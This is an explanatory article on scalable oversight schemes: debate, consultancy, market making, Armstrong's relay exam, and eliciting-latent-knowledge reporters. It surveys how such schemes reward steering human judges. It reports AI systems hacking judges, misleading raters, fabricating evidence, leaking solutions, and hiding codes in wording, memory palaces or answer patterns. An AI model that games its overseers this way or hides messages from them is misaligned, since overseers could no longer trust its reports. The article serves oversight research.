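# AI oversight that passes through a human judge or messenger, and when it rewards steering the human

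## What it means to place a human between AI systems

In scalable oversight, a weaker overseer supervises an AI whose work it could not check unaided. Several methods for doing this place a human between AI systems. In debate, two AIs argue against each other and a judge, usually a human, decides who is right. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In market making, one AI predicts what the human will finally believe while another tries to move the belief away from that prediction. In a relay, the human takes in information from one AI, then passes it on or uses it while another AI questions them. All of these designs score the AIs by what the human says or does, because nobody can directly observe what the human understands.

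*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were applying it to systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2026 paper also reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production, so the public evidence about these designs comes from experiments and argument.

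### Why developers want the human there

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers collect the ratings, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate them, and then optimise the first model to score well with the reward model. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues consider human judgements critical at every stage of this kind of training, from curating the data to auditing the finished system.

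Human oversight relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which introduced debate, gives examples where they probably can't, such as an agent working in a computer-security environment or one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds that a system that learns only from human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what humans call the best answer. It can then produce plausible errors without intending to deceive.

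In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) does not simply trust the answer an AI picks, because it may not be the one the AI's evidence best supports. He wants every answer that people rely on to trace back to a point where a human fully understood why it was correct, with the AI used only as a tool for reaching that understanding. Such designs use the AI's knowledge to inform a human, whose judgment is the one trusted. The hope is that judging an argument takes less skill than producing it. OpenAI compared the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

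*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) offers some early support for the hope. It used a test called sandwiching, in which less expert people try to match a more expert group with a model's help. Simply questioning the model in conversation worked imperfectly, but better than expected, on two hard question-answering tasks.

In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. They point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too many for a human to judge quickly. Many experiments therefore use a weaker AI in place of the human judge, and whether findings carry over from one kind of judge to the other is an open question.

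### Message, response, reward

In all of these designs, an AI sees a situation $s$ and sends a message $m$. The human reads the message and gives a response $h$, which may be a verdict, a stated belief or an answer to a question. A rule $R$ then turns the response into a reward, and training makes high-reward messages more common. The human's understanding can affect the reward only by changing $h$, so the AI gets the same reward whether a person presses "accept" because they followed the argument or because they liked its tone.

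Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, formalize a version of this for persuasion. A sender wants a receiver to believe a claim. The receiver's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at $\mu_0$ and ends at $\mu_T$ after $T$ messages. The sender's effectiveness is $\mu_T - \mu_0$. This measure doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or how the sender argued for it, so they need a separate alignment score to rule out fabrication and coercion.

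The designs differ mainly in $R$.

| Scoring rule | Design | Response that counts | When the AI earns reward | A way to earn it without informing the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a verdict | Consultancy, debate | Accept or reject; choice of winner | The judge sides with it (in debate, at the opponent's expense) | A confident tone, selective evidence |
| Predicting a belief | Market making | The belief the human finally states | The prediction lands close to that belief | Forecasting the human's mistakes and leaving them in place |
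| Moving a belief | Market making | The same final belief | The belief ends up far from the prediction | Any message that shifts the belief, true or false |
| Accuracy on later questions | Relay | Answers the human gives afterwards | The human answers correctly | Phrases to recite, if the AI can foresee the questions |

A judge can give a partial verdict. In the debate set-up Bowman describes, a judge who is 75% confident in one side gives that debater a small positive reward and the other a small negative one. Market making has been tested much less than debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) credits it to Hubinger in 2020 and lists it among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. A month later, *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) described an implementation that ran full cycles of the market-making game.

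Accuracy on later questions is the best rule in the table in one respect, because only it compares the human's response with the truth. But it requires someone to know the correct answers to those questions, and developers want oversight most where nobody does. Rules based on verdicts or beliefs still work on questions that nobody can mark, but without an answer key they don't distinguish a judge who is right from one who is merely convinced.

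### Reward hacking and judge hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's predictable errors. The errors must be predictable because training can't teach a system to exploit random ones. If a judge regularly trusts long answers, for example, training rewards length. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that participants in a debate can steer their arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots.

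The clearest demonstrations use AI judges and arithmetic, because researchers can look up the right answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school maths problems, using rewards from a judge that saw each solution but not the answer key. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. One accepted solution was right until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so it still had room to improve. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end.

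Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, treats this as a structural failure of judging a shown answer without a reference. At larger scale, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLHF with an AI supplying the feedback), trained a Gemini model against a weaker Gemini judge and found that reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. They expect a similar problem with human judges once a model's work goes slightly beyond what people can evaluate accurately.

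Direct evidence about people is more contested. Wen and colleagues paid people to check a model's answers under time limits, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. On reading-comprehension questions, with a general-purpose reward model, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. But the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was not given the stories. With a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

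The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that this incentive is strongest when the model cannot score well by being right. If the model can find the true answer and the judge can recognise it, honesty may earn a higher score. This is somewhat reassuring for easy questions, but less so for the harder ones that motivate scalable oversight.

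The experiment by Wei and colleagues shows what can happen when models are rewarded only for changing beliefs. Their models played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence and another AI as juror. Against a juror who started out sceptical, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. Misrepresentation, coercive language and ordinary logical argument were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Not all of the fabrication looked deliberate, since later versions of the models were worse at recognising their own fabrications as false.

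### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A human reads each answer and a message arguing for it, then accepts or rejects the answer with no other way to check it. If the AI sends a confident pitch, the human accepts 85% of right and wrong answers alike. If it sends an explanation that exposes its reasoning, including any errors, the human accepts 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

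| | Confident pitch | Sound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 51 | 42 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 34 | 8 |
| Total acceptances | 85 | 50 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 40) | 6 | 32 |
| Correct verdicts (right accepted plus wrong rejected) | 57 | 74 |

Under a rule that gives the AI one point per acceptance, the pitch earns 85 points and the explanation 50, so training favours the pitch. The human reaches 57 correct verdicts with the pitch, compared with 74 with the explanation and 60 if they accepted everything unread. Acceptance also stops being evidence that an answer is right, because 60% of the answers accepted after a pitch are right, the same as the AI's overall rate. After an explanation, 84% are.

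The algebra shows where the conflict sits. Let $p$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $a$ the rate at which the human accepts right answers, and $b$ the rate at which the human accepts wrong ones. Then

$$\text{acceptances} = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \text{correct verdicts} = pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

Raising $a$ increases acceptances and correct verdicts equally, while raising $b$ increases acceptances by as much as it reduces correct verdicts. The reward therefore conflicts with the goal only on wrong answers.

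The acceptance rates are assumptions about one human and would differ for another. Bowman wants judges who commit to an answer only when they have fully satisfactory reasons for it, and who otherwise stay at 50-50 even if one debater clearly performed better. The pitch might lose most of its advantage with such a judge.

The number of correct verdicts is also an imperfect measure. If the AI got 95 of the 100 questions right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the pitch would produce 81.5 correct verdicts on average and the explanation 70.5. The human would look more accurate with the pitch while still accepting wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

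### Training signal or one-off aid

The row of the example that matters more depends on how the human's response is used. In training, the response feeds back into the AI over many rounds, and total acceptances matter more because the AI learns to raise them. In one-off use, a person reads the advice or the debate once and makes a decision, so the number of correct verdicts matters more. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the everyday case, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, has the structure of consultancy.

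The two uses also require different things of the human. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the first debater's opening answer once training is over, so the judge needs to reach the right verdicts but doesn't need to be able to explain them a day later. A patient choosing a treatment with an AI adviser's help needs more than a correct verdict, because new questions will come up after the conversation ends. The uses are not fully separate, though, because the adviser may have been trained with rewards for human approval and would then bring habits from that training to the conversation.

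### What would count as understanding

Understanding here means the human's ability to correctly answer new questions about the subject, beyond the one the AI argued. Whether the human can answer such questions, has confidence that matches their accuracy, and rejects wrong answers is better evidence of understanding than a single verdict.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, directly tested whether the benefit of reading a debate carries over to a related question. A participant might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. They read this as a sign that the benefit carried over, partly because people who answered the question the AIs had actually debated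 did about equally well. The evidence is thin, because the gain on related questions was not statistically significant. The estimated difference between the two groups ran from 15 points one way to 13 the other, which is consistent with full transfer but also with fairly little.

Confidence is calibrated when people who report being 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. In the same study, judgements after debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. More confident judgements were therefore more likely to be right, but even the most confident judges were overconfident. Consultancy raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy, as one would expect if the consultants persuaded people without informing them.

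A test of whether people reject wrong answers has to include some. Carro and colleagues had the consultant argue for the true statement in one run and the false one in another, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. Researchers also need to look at how often people accept right answers, because someone who rejects everything will reject every wrong answer. In the worked example, the sound explanation leads the human to reject 32 of the 40 wrong answers, but also 18 of the 60 right ones.

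Transfer is probably the hardest of these to fake, and it can reveal a problem that the verdict hides. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce the correct verdict from individually accurate statements whose selection and framing still push the human towards a particular reading of the evidence. The human then gets the current question right but may bring a slanted view of the evidence to the next one.

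## Carrying a message through a human to a second AI

If the ability to answer new questions about something is good evidence that a human has understood it, developers could reward an AI for giving the human that ability. In 2017, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to do this. In the simplest version, one AI has to communicate facts to another AI through a human. The hope is that the facts can only arrive intact if the human understood them.

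In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), Armstrong is less worried about lies than about true answers that nobody can use. He considers it conceptually easy to get the truth out of an AI by having it report some formal property of its model of the world. But the AI might truthfully report that a plan would lower the incidence of cancer when the plan would do so by killing everyone. Other true statements might mean nothing even to an expert. If the programmers had a good formal definition of having cancer but none of being alive, they could learn that a plan would end cancer without being able to tell whether anyone would survive it.

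Human biases add another difficulty, because a listener who tends to over-correct might get a more accurate picture from an inaccurate statement than from the truth. Without a way to measure the accuracy of the listener's picture, it is hard to discuss whether an AI should ever make such a statement.

### Carrying without understanding

Armstrong immediately pointed out a problem with his own idea. A human can pass on a message without understanding it, as when someone delivers a sealed letter or repeats a sentence in a language they don't speak. The second AI would also earn its reward by extracting whatever it could from the human and inferring what the first AI meant, even if the human understood none of it.

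*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a similar case outside any experiment, in which Reddit users who had become devoted to chatbot personas copied messages between the personas. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The author presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. This is one anecdote, and nobody had set up a reward for getting a message across, but it shows how little a human relay needs to contribute.

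### The exam, step by step

Armstrong's revised design tests the human directly. He accepts that exams may not measure everything about understanding, but he considers passing them a necessary part of it. He would want to know what someone's better understanding of a subject consisted of if they still couldn't answer any new questions about it.

In the revised design, one AI acts as a teacher and the other as a translator.

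1. Both AIs start with the same beliefs about a subject, in the form of a probability distribution $P$.
2. The designers choose a very large number $N$ of formally defined yes/no questions. Under $P$, each has close to a 50% chance of being true. For every question, the set also contains its negation.
3. The teacher receives new evidence and updates its beliefs to $P'$. The translator does not receive the evidence.
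4. The teacher talks to the human and tries to convey $P'$.
5. A random draw picks one question. The translator, which never sees or hears the human, explains the question in terms that people are likely to understand.
6. The human answers yes or no, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is correct.

Suppose the subject is a city's water network, and the teacher learns that the pump serving the north bank has failed. The question drawn is whether the pressure at junction 408 will be below a certain value at noon on Tuesday. The translator has the map but doesn't know the pump has failed. It asks the human whether homes near the north bridge will have weak water pressure then. A human who understood the teacher says yes.

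Each rule blocks a particular way of cheating.

| Rule | Cheat that it blocks |
|---|---|
| The human faces one random question from a set too large to memorise | The teacher has the human learn a list of answers |
| The teacher doesn't know the question in advance and can't advise the human afterwards | The teacher tells the human what to say |
| The translator lacks the new evidence | The translator puts the answer into its explanation |
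| Each question is close to 50-50 under $P$ | The translator guesses the answer from background knowledge and passes on the guess |
| The set contains every question's negation | The teacher tells the human always to say "no" |
| The translator never observes the human | The translator extracts the teacher's message and works out the answer itself |
| The exam comes as a surprise | The teacher explains things properly only when it expects an exam |

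The negations are needed because new evidence can shift many answers in the same direction. If 99% of the correct answers were "no", the teacher could skip the lesson and tell the human to say "no" every time. With the negations, exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes", so a human who always gives the same answer scores 50% whatever the evidence.

The surprise exam saves human effort because it takes place only with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which Armstrong put at about one in a thousand in his original proposal. If the human would answer correctly with probability $a$, the teacher's expected reward per conversation is $\varepsilon a$. The teacher still does best by giving the explanation with the highest $a$, as long as it can't tell which conversations will end in an exam. But training gets much less information. A million conversations would produce about 1,000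 exams, each with a single question that a human who had learned nothing would get right half the time.

### When the teacher knows the question

Research on AI tutors shows that it matters a lot whether the tutor knows the question the student will be tested on. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another model, which played a student working on maths problems. In one version, the tutor's reward depended only on whether the student could solve the problem after the conversation, and the tutor knew the problem because they had just discussed it.

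After this training, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before. It also scored much better on the reward's measure of teaching, since a conversation with it raised the student's success rate by 36 percentage points instead of 11. When the researchers added a penalty for conversations that AI judges rejected as poor teaching, one setting produced a tutor that gave away the solution in only 10.6% of conversations and still raised the student's success rate by 25 points. But the penalty made the reward depend partly on a judge's opinion again, which leaves room for judge hacking. Armstrong's random question is an attempt to do without such a judge.

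The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes a trade-off that would also affect his exam. Frequent, immediate rewards are easy for a tutor to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to real learning but noisy. The survey includes one encouraging result from a five-month deployment in a high school, where students did better on an unassisted final exam when a system adapted the order of practice problems to each student than when the order was fixed. However, this is evidence about choosing exercises well, not about explaining something the student could not otherwise check.

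### The memory-palace objection

A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* proposed a way for the two AIs to pass the exam together without teaching the human anything. The teacher compresses its evidence into a short code, which the human memorises using a memory palace, a technique for remembering items by picturing them in a familiar building. The translator then recovers the code from the human and uses it to answer the question.

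Armstrong replied that the translator gets no information from the human, so it can't recover anything. But he worried that a similar trick might work, and the commenter found one. The translator doesn't need to know the code's contents if it can tell the human where to look. It could replace an incomprehensible question about proteins with "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm color?" The human would then check and answer correctly without learning what the original question was about.

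Armstrong agreed that this could work if the human was willing and did better with the code than with real understanding. He called the trick brittle because both AIs need the exact sequence, and he suggested breaking it by making them less certain about each other. The trick would be brittle between two AIs that had never interacted, but AIs trained together for a shared reward would have many chances to settle on a code, just as they might learn to hide one in ordinary-looking answers. Two copies of one model might also find the same code independently. One way to make the AIs less certain about each other would be to use a translator from another developer, with no shared training.

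Armstrong was mainly unsure whether memorised data would do better than something like understanding when there are more than a billion possible questions. The answer depends heavily on how the questions are related.

### What 20 memorised bits can do

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no facts, each independent of the others and equally likely to be true or false. The human memorises 20 bits, for example 20 objects that are each either a warm or a cool colour. If each bit records one fact, the human knows 20 answers and guesses the other 980:

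$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 980 \times 0.5}{1000} = 0.51.$$

A lesson that brings the human to 60% accuracy easily beats this code. With a million facts, the code's accuracy would fall to 50.001%, which is why Armstrong wants $N$ to be so large.

But recording individual facts is a poor use of the 20 bits. The teacher could instead divide the facts into 20 blocks of 50 and use each bit to record whether most of the answers in a block are "yes". The translator directs the human to the bit for the right block. For one bit that covers $n$ facts in this way, *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) gives an accuracy of approximately

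$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}},$$

which is 55.6% when $n = 50$.

A cleverer code can improve accuracy only up to a limit. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues proved in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* that a message from which a reader can recover any one of $m$ independent bits with probability $p$ must contain at least $(1 - H(p))m$ bits. Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty that remains about each answer. With 20 bits and 1,000 facts, accuracy can't exceed about 58%.

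The same limit applies to honest teaching. However good the lesson is, the human must retain at least 119 bits of information about these questions to answer 70% of them correctly. Teaching therefore beats the code only if people retain more from a meaningful explanation than from a list of arbitrary symbols. They probably do, and Armstrong relied on this when another commenter suggested that the AIs could compress a lookup table from reworded questions to answers. He replied that the table would have to run on a human mind, and that understanding helps people run such a table.

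However, a subject made up of a thousand independent facts is unusual. In most real subjects a few causes explain many outcomes, so the code can be much shorter. Suppose the 1,000 answers concern the water network and depend on which of 20 pumps are working, with 50 questions for each pump. $P$ already includes which pump serves which junction, so the translator only needs to be told which pumps have failed, and 20 bits are enough for that.

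| What the 20 bits record | How the 1,000 answers are related | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 individual answers | Independent | 51% |
| The majority answer in each of 20 blocks | Independent | 55.6% |
| Anything, using the best possible code | Independent | At most about 58% |
| The state of 20 pumps | Each answer matches its pump's state 90% of the time | 90% |
| The state of 20 pumps | Each answer always matches its pump's state | 100% |

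Making $N$ larger doesn't necessarily help here. Comparing the pressure at every pair of 1,000 junctions, at 1,000 times, would give almost 500 million questions. But if the state of the pumps determined all the answers, the translator could still answer correctly by asking about a couple of colours.

The exam gives the same score to someone who knows that the north pump has failed and someone who knows that the third object is red. The difference would show if anyone other than the translator asked the question, because only the person who knows about the pump could answer. A designer could therefore have people reword some of the questions, at least where they understand the formal versions well enough.

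*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) uses a different safeguard with AI students. The teacher model sees the solution and earns reward when its explanation makes that solution likely to the student model. A second part of the reward checks that each step would make sense to a student who had seen only the question, which discourages explanations that just repeat the solution. A similar check might catch an arbitrary code, but the check uses the probabilities that the student model assigns to each word, and there is no equivalent measurement for a human.

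### Who supplies the answers and the questions

One reader of the original proposal asked what connected the teacher's explanation to reality, because the teacher could explain something false but easy and the human would then answer every question as expected. The reader added that if people already trusted the teacher, it could quiz the human itself and the second AI would be unnecessary. Armstrong answered that neither AI chooses the questions. He also said he was trying to define a trustworthy answer as one that leaves the human able to answer questions about the subject reasonably well.

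This handles the choice of topic better than it handles the marking. Armstrong allows the human's answer to count as correct if it is accurate by the teacher's own estimate, but then the exam only tests whether the human has picked up the teacher's beliefs. If the teacher can adjust the estimate it reports, it may get more reward for teaching a simple falsehood than a difficult truth. To prevent this, the designers would need to read the estimate from the teacher's model in a way that the exam reward could not influence. They could instead mark the answer against what actually happens, but Armstrong mainly had in mind questions about what the world would look like if some event occurred, and the answers can't be observed unless it does.

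It is also unclear how many subjects could supply suitable questions. Another commenter struggled to think of questions that a machine could generate in huge numbers and that people could understand only with a translator's help. The commenter instead thought of questions like whether the 2,356th parameter of a complicated system would exceed 21.783 at a certain time, and it's hard to see how rewording could make that meaningful to a person. If people can understand the questions without help, Armstrong notes that they might simply have the AI answer many of them directly. The exam is most useful between these two cases, but nobody in the discussion gave a convincing example.

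Another commenter pointed out that most of the differences between $P$ and $P'$ could be trivial to humans, so a human could do well on even a good set of questions while missing the few differences that matter. Armstrong accepted this. The same commenter also worried about how to find two AIs that differed only by a known piece of evidence, which might require restoring an earlier copy of the teacher. Armstrong thought this was less serious because it concerned how to implement a goal he had now described. Someone else suggested having a third AI write questions that the teacher could answer and the human could not, but acknowledged that the reward would need more work to produce questions that were hard without being impossible.

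Armstrong returned to the problem of importance in *Understanding the important facts* (2017). The exam could give as much credit for knowing the air pressure in Antarctica as for knowing whether any free humans exist. He suggested counting people as understanding the important facts about a world if no short statement that made their beliefs more accurate would radically change how good they think it is. Learning that brain slugs controlled everyone in an apparently happy world would change most people's assessment of it, so anyone who hadn't heard about the slugs would fail this test.

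But true statements can also mislead, so he weakened the condition. The new condition allows a statement to change the person's assessment if further accurate statements would change it back, for example by explaining that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat. This fixes the example but may make the test too easy to pass. An AI with a huge number of true statements to choose from could probably find some that would restore almost any first impression, and the condition doesn't specify which statement should come last.

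### The assumption that the AI can't take over the human

The exam also needs some protection against an AI that can take over a human mind. In *Hacking humans*, Armstrong distinguishes between getting a person to take a specific action, changing their values, and overwhelming their independence so that they become a weak extension of the AI. He claims that, given other reasonable precautions, using humans as a "truth channel" is safe from the first two but not from the third.

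He doesn't explain his reasoning there. Tricking a person into a particular action is probably not much use when the teacher doesn't know what the question will be, and changing the person's values doesn't supply correct answers. But a person with no independence left could carry any code the teacher chose. The claim about values seems too optimistic if it means that the exam would prevent such changes. The teacher earns the same reward for a correct answer whether or not it has also made the human more trusting or more anxious, so the exam neither encourages nor discourages side effects that don't affect accuracy.

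Armstrong recognised that limiting an AI to ordinary conversation might not make its influence safe, because it could affect people as strongly as brainwashing does while using only methods that people accept from each other. As a rough test, he proposed that if an AI can convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, conversations under those conditions are unlikely to be a reliable guide to the truth.

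### Separating the AI that proposes from the AI that explains

A July 2020 proposal took the idea of testing people's abilities and applied it to debate. A debater normally both proposes a solution and helps the human think about it, and has an incentive to be convincing. The proposal gives these two jobs to separate AIs. An option generator predicts which solution the human would choose, and ideally has no contact with the human and no way to influence their values. An epistemic helper explains the options and has no solution of its own to defend.

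The author's example is a choice between holidays in Bali and Alaska for someone who has no passport but could get one quickly. A debater arguing for Bali would avoid mentioning the passport because it gives the other side an argument. A helper would have no such reason to leave it out, and someone who might choose Bali needs to know about it.

The hard part is deciding how to reward the helper. The author suggests testing whether people get better at predicting events or solving problems, and mentions Armstrong's exam as another option. A commenter objected that a helper rewarded for accurate predictions would have an incentive to influence both which predictions people make and how events turn out. The author agreed that the helper could steer the world towards easy questions, but expected that in many cases improving the human's predictions would be much easier than making the world more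 predictable.

Another option is to stay close to the usual debate and have people rate how insightful each contribution seemed. The author warns that a helper trained on these ratings would, by default, learn to make people feel helped instead of helping them.

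## Answers written for humans but scored by another AI

In several proposals from 2022, one AI answers questions in terms that a human would use, and it earns reward if the answers help a second AI with some task. No person is involved in the scoring, whereas Armstrong's design has someone sit an exam. The hope is similar, that answers in human language should be most useful when they are honest.

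The proposals were attempts at eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI to report honestly what it knows, even about things people can't check.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

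The predictor presumably has to represent tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly afterward. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on scenarios where people are sure of the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious.

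Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human concepts. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that.

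The two reporters agree whenever people understand what happened. When the tampering is too good for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this problem. Suppose the people or systems that evaluate an AI's answers make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable AIs may then produce one that simulates the evaluators. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that give the honest reporter an advantage, and usefulness to a second AI was meant to be such an advantage.

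### Why honest answers might help most

The Alignment Research Center, which introduced the diamond example, ran a contest for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the most common idea among the winners was usefulness to another AI.

A simpler idea was to reward answers that vary with what is really happening. If the video is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different ones. But a reporter could also get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a world that fits the video, then describing that world. Its answers would vary a lot without showing what had happened.

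Requiring the answers to be useful was supposed to rule this out. In the most common version, the second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. In other versions, the second AI predicts future observations or acts in the physical world, for example by defending the sensors.

Answers from a human simulator add little to what is already in the video. Randomised answers may contain information about the predictor's state, but extracting it could take an enormous amount of computation. Honest answers contain that information in a simple form, so they should help most if the second AI has limited computing power.

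### Codes in wording and in arbitrary answers

The Alignment Research Center first pointed out that a reporter can hide information in its phrasing. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The pedestal still has the diamond on it" mean the same thing to a person, but the reporter can use the choice between them to signal something else to the second AI. With two possible phrasings for each of 30 answers, the reporter can send 30 extra bits without changing what any answer means.

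Restricting the reporter to "yes" and "no" removes this channel but leaves another. The developers have no training answers for the many questions that the reporter can answer and a human cannot, so the reporter can give any answers to these and use the pattern as a code. This code can carry more information than the true answers would, unless the true answers have maximum entropy, meaning that they are independent and each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

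Suppose there are 30 such questions. If the reporter chooses every answer freely, the answers can carry 30 bits. If it answers honestly, and the second AI could already have predicted each answer with 90% confidence, each one carries only

$$H(0.9) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

Thirty independent answers then carry about 14 bits, less than half as much as the code. The gap grows as the honest answers become more predictable.

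| How predictable each honest answer is | Bits in 30 honest answers | Bits in 30 freely chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 70% | 26.4 | 30 |
| 90% | 14.1 | 30 |
| 99% | 2.4 | 30 |

These figures favor honest answers because they assume the answers are independent. If all 30 depended only on whether someone had hacked the camera, the honest answers would carry at most one bit in total.

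How much the extra bits help depends on the second AI's task. If the task is to guess the predictor's activations, they help a lot, because there is almost no limit to the detail that could improve the guess. If the second AI only has to decide whether to send a guard, one honest answer may be as useful as any code. But the reward would be the same if both AIs used "yes" to mean that the diamond was gone, so the reward alone wouldn't keep the words to their ordinary meanings. Only the questions whose answers people already know would do that, and those cover only the easy cases.

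The Alignment Research Center thought reporters would almost always have these two channels available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that either channel could defeat.

### Codes in the choice of a plausible world

Many entrants proposed fixes for the simple codes, such as stripping out any information in the phrasing or asking only questions with a few possible answers. Another fix was to require the answers to be consistent with each other. For example, the reporter can't answer both that the thief left through the door and that the door stayed shut all night. The answers must then describe a single possible world, which makes a code much harder to compute.

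A reporter could still hide information in its choice of which world to describe. Suppose 1,024 consistent accounts of the night fit the video and seem equally plausible to a person. The reporter's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information without surprising the person who reads it.

Some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have almost no connection to anything else the developers ask about, so the reporter could say anything about them without contradicting itself. Developers can avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but they can't avoid asking about tampering. Once a person thinks someone may have tampered with the camera, the video no longer establishes what happened in the room, and the reporter can choose many of the details freely. Even its answer about whether tampering took place, which is what the developers wanted to find out, may become part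 of the code.

The Alignment Research Center didn't know whether a reporter could compute such a code efficiently in general. It treated efficient computation as an extra pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only under it. This follows from its research approach, which counts a method as a failure if anyone can describe a plausible situation in which it would go wrong, however unlikely. The counterexamples therefore show that the reward doesn't guarantee honesty, though training might not usually produce a code.

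In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in current models but thought enough optimisation would probably produce them.

A follow-up to one contest entry, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, suggests training two networks to write notes about their internal states. The information each network hides in its notes should take a different form, so training one network to write notes like the other's, and like its own earlier ones, should favour the content that humans can read. This resembles using another developer's translator in Armstrong's exam, but these networks train together and so could still settle on a shared code.

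### Forcing predictions through questions and answers

One of the winning proposals, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, makes the predictor depend on the reporter. In the original set-up, the predictor works on its own and the reporter is an addition. In their version, the reporter takes in the observations, and the predictor has to work out the rest of the video by asking the reporter questions, which is its only source of information about the scene.

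The system learns to predict the second half of each video while reinforcement learning teaches the predictor which questions to ask. At the same time, the reporter trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its answers close to ordinary language.

If the reporter only says what a person would believe, the predictor gets none of what the AI understands and the person doesn't. Its predictions should then be worse in situations that take more than human understanding to predict. An honest reporter would pass on as much of the AI's knowledge as human concepts can express. The argument only works if the training data includes enough of these difficult situations, since otherwise human understanding would be good enough to make the predictions.

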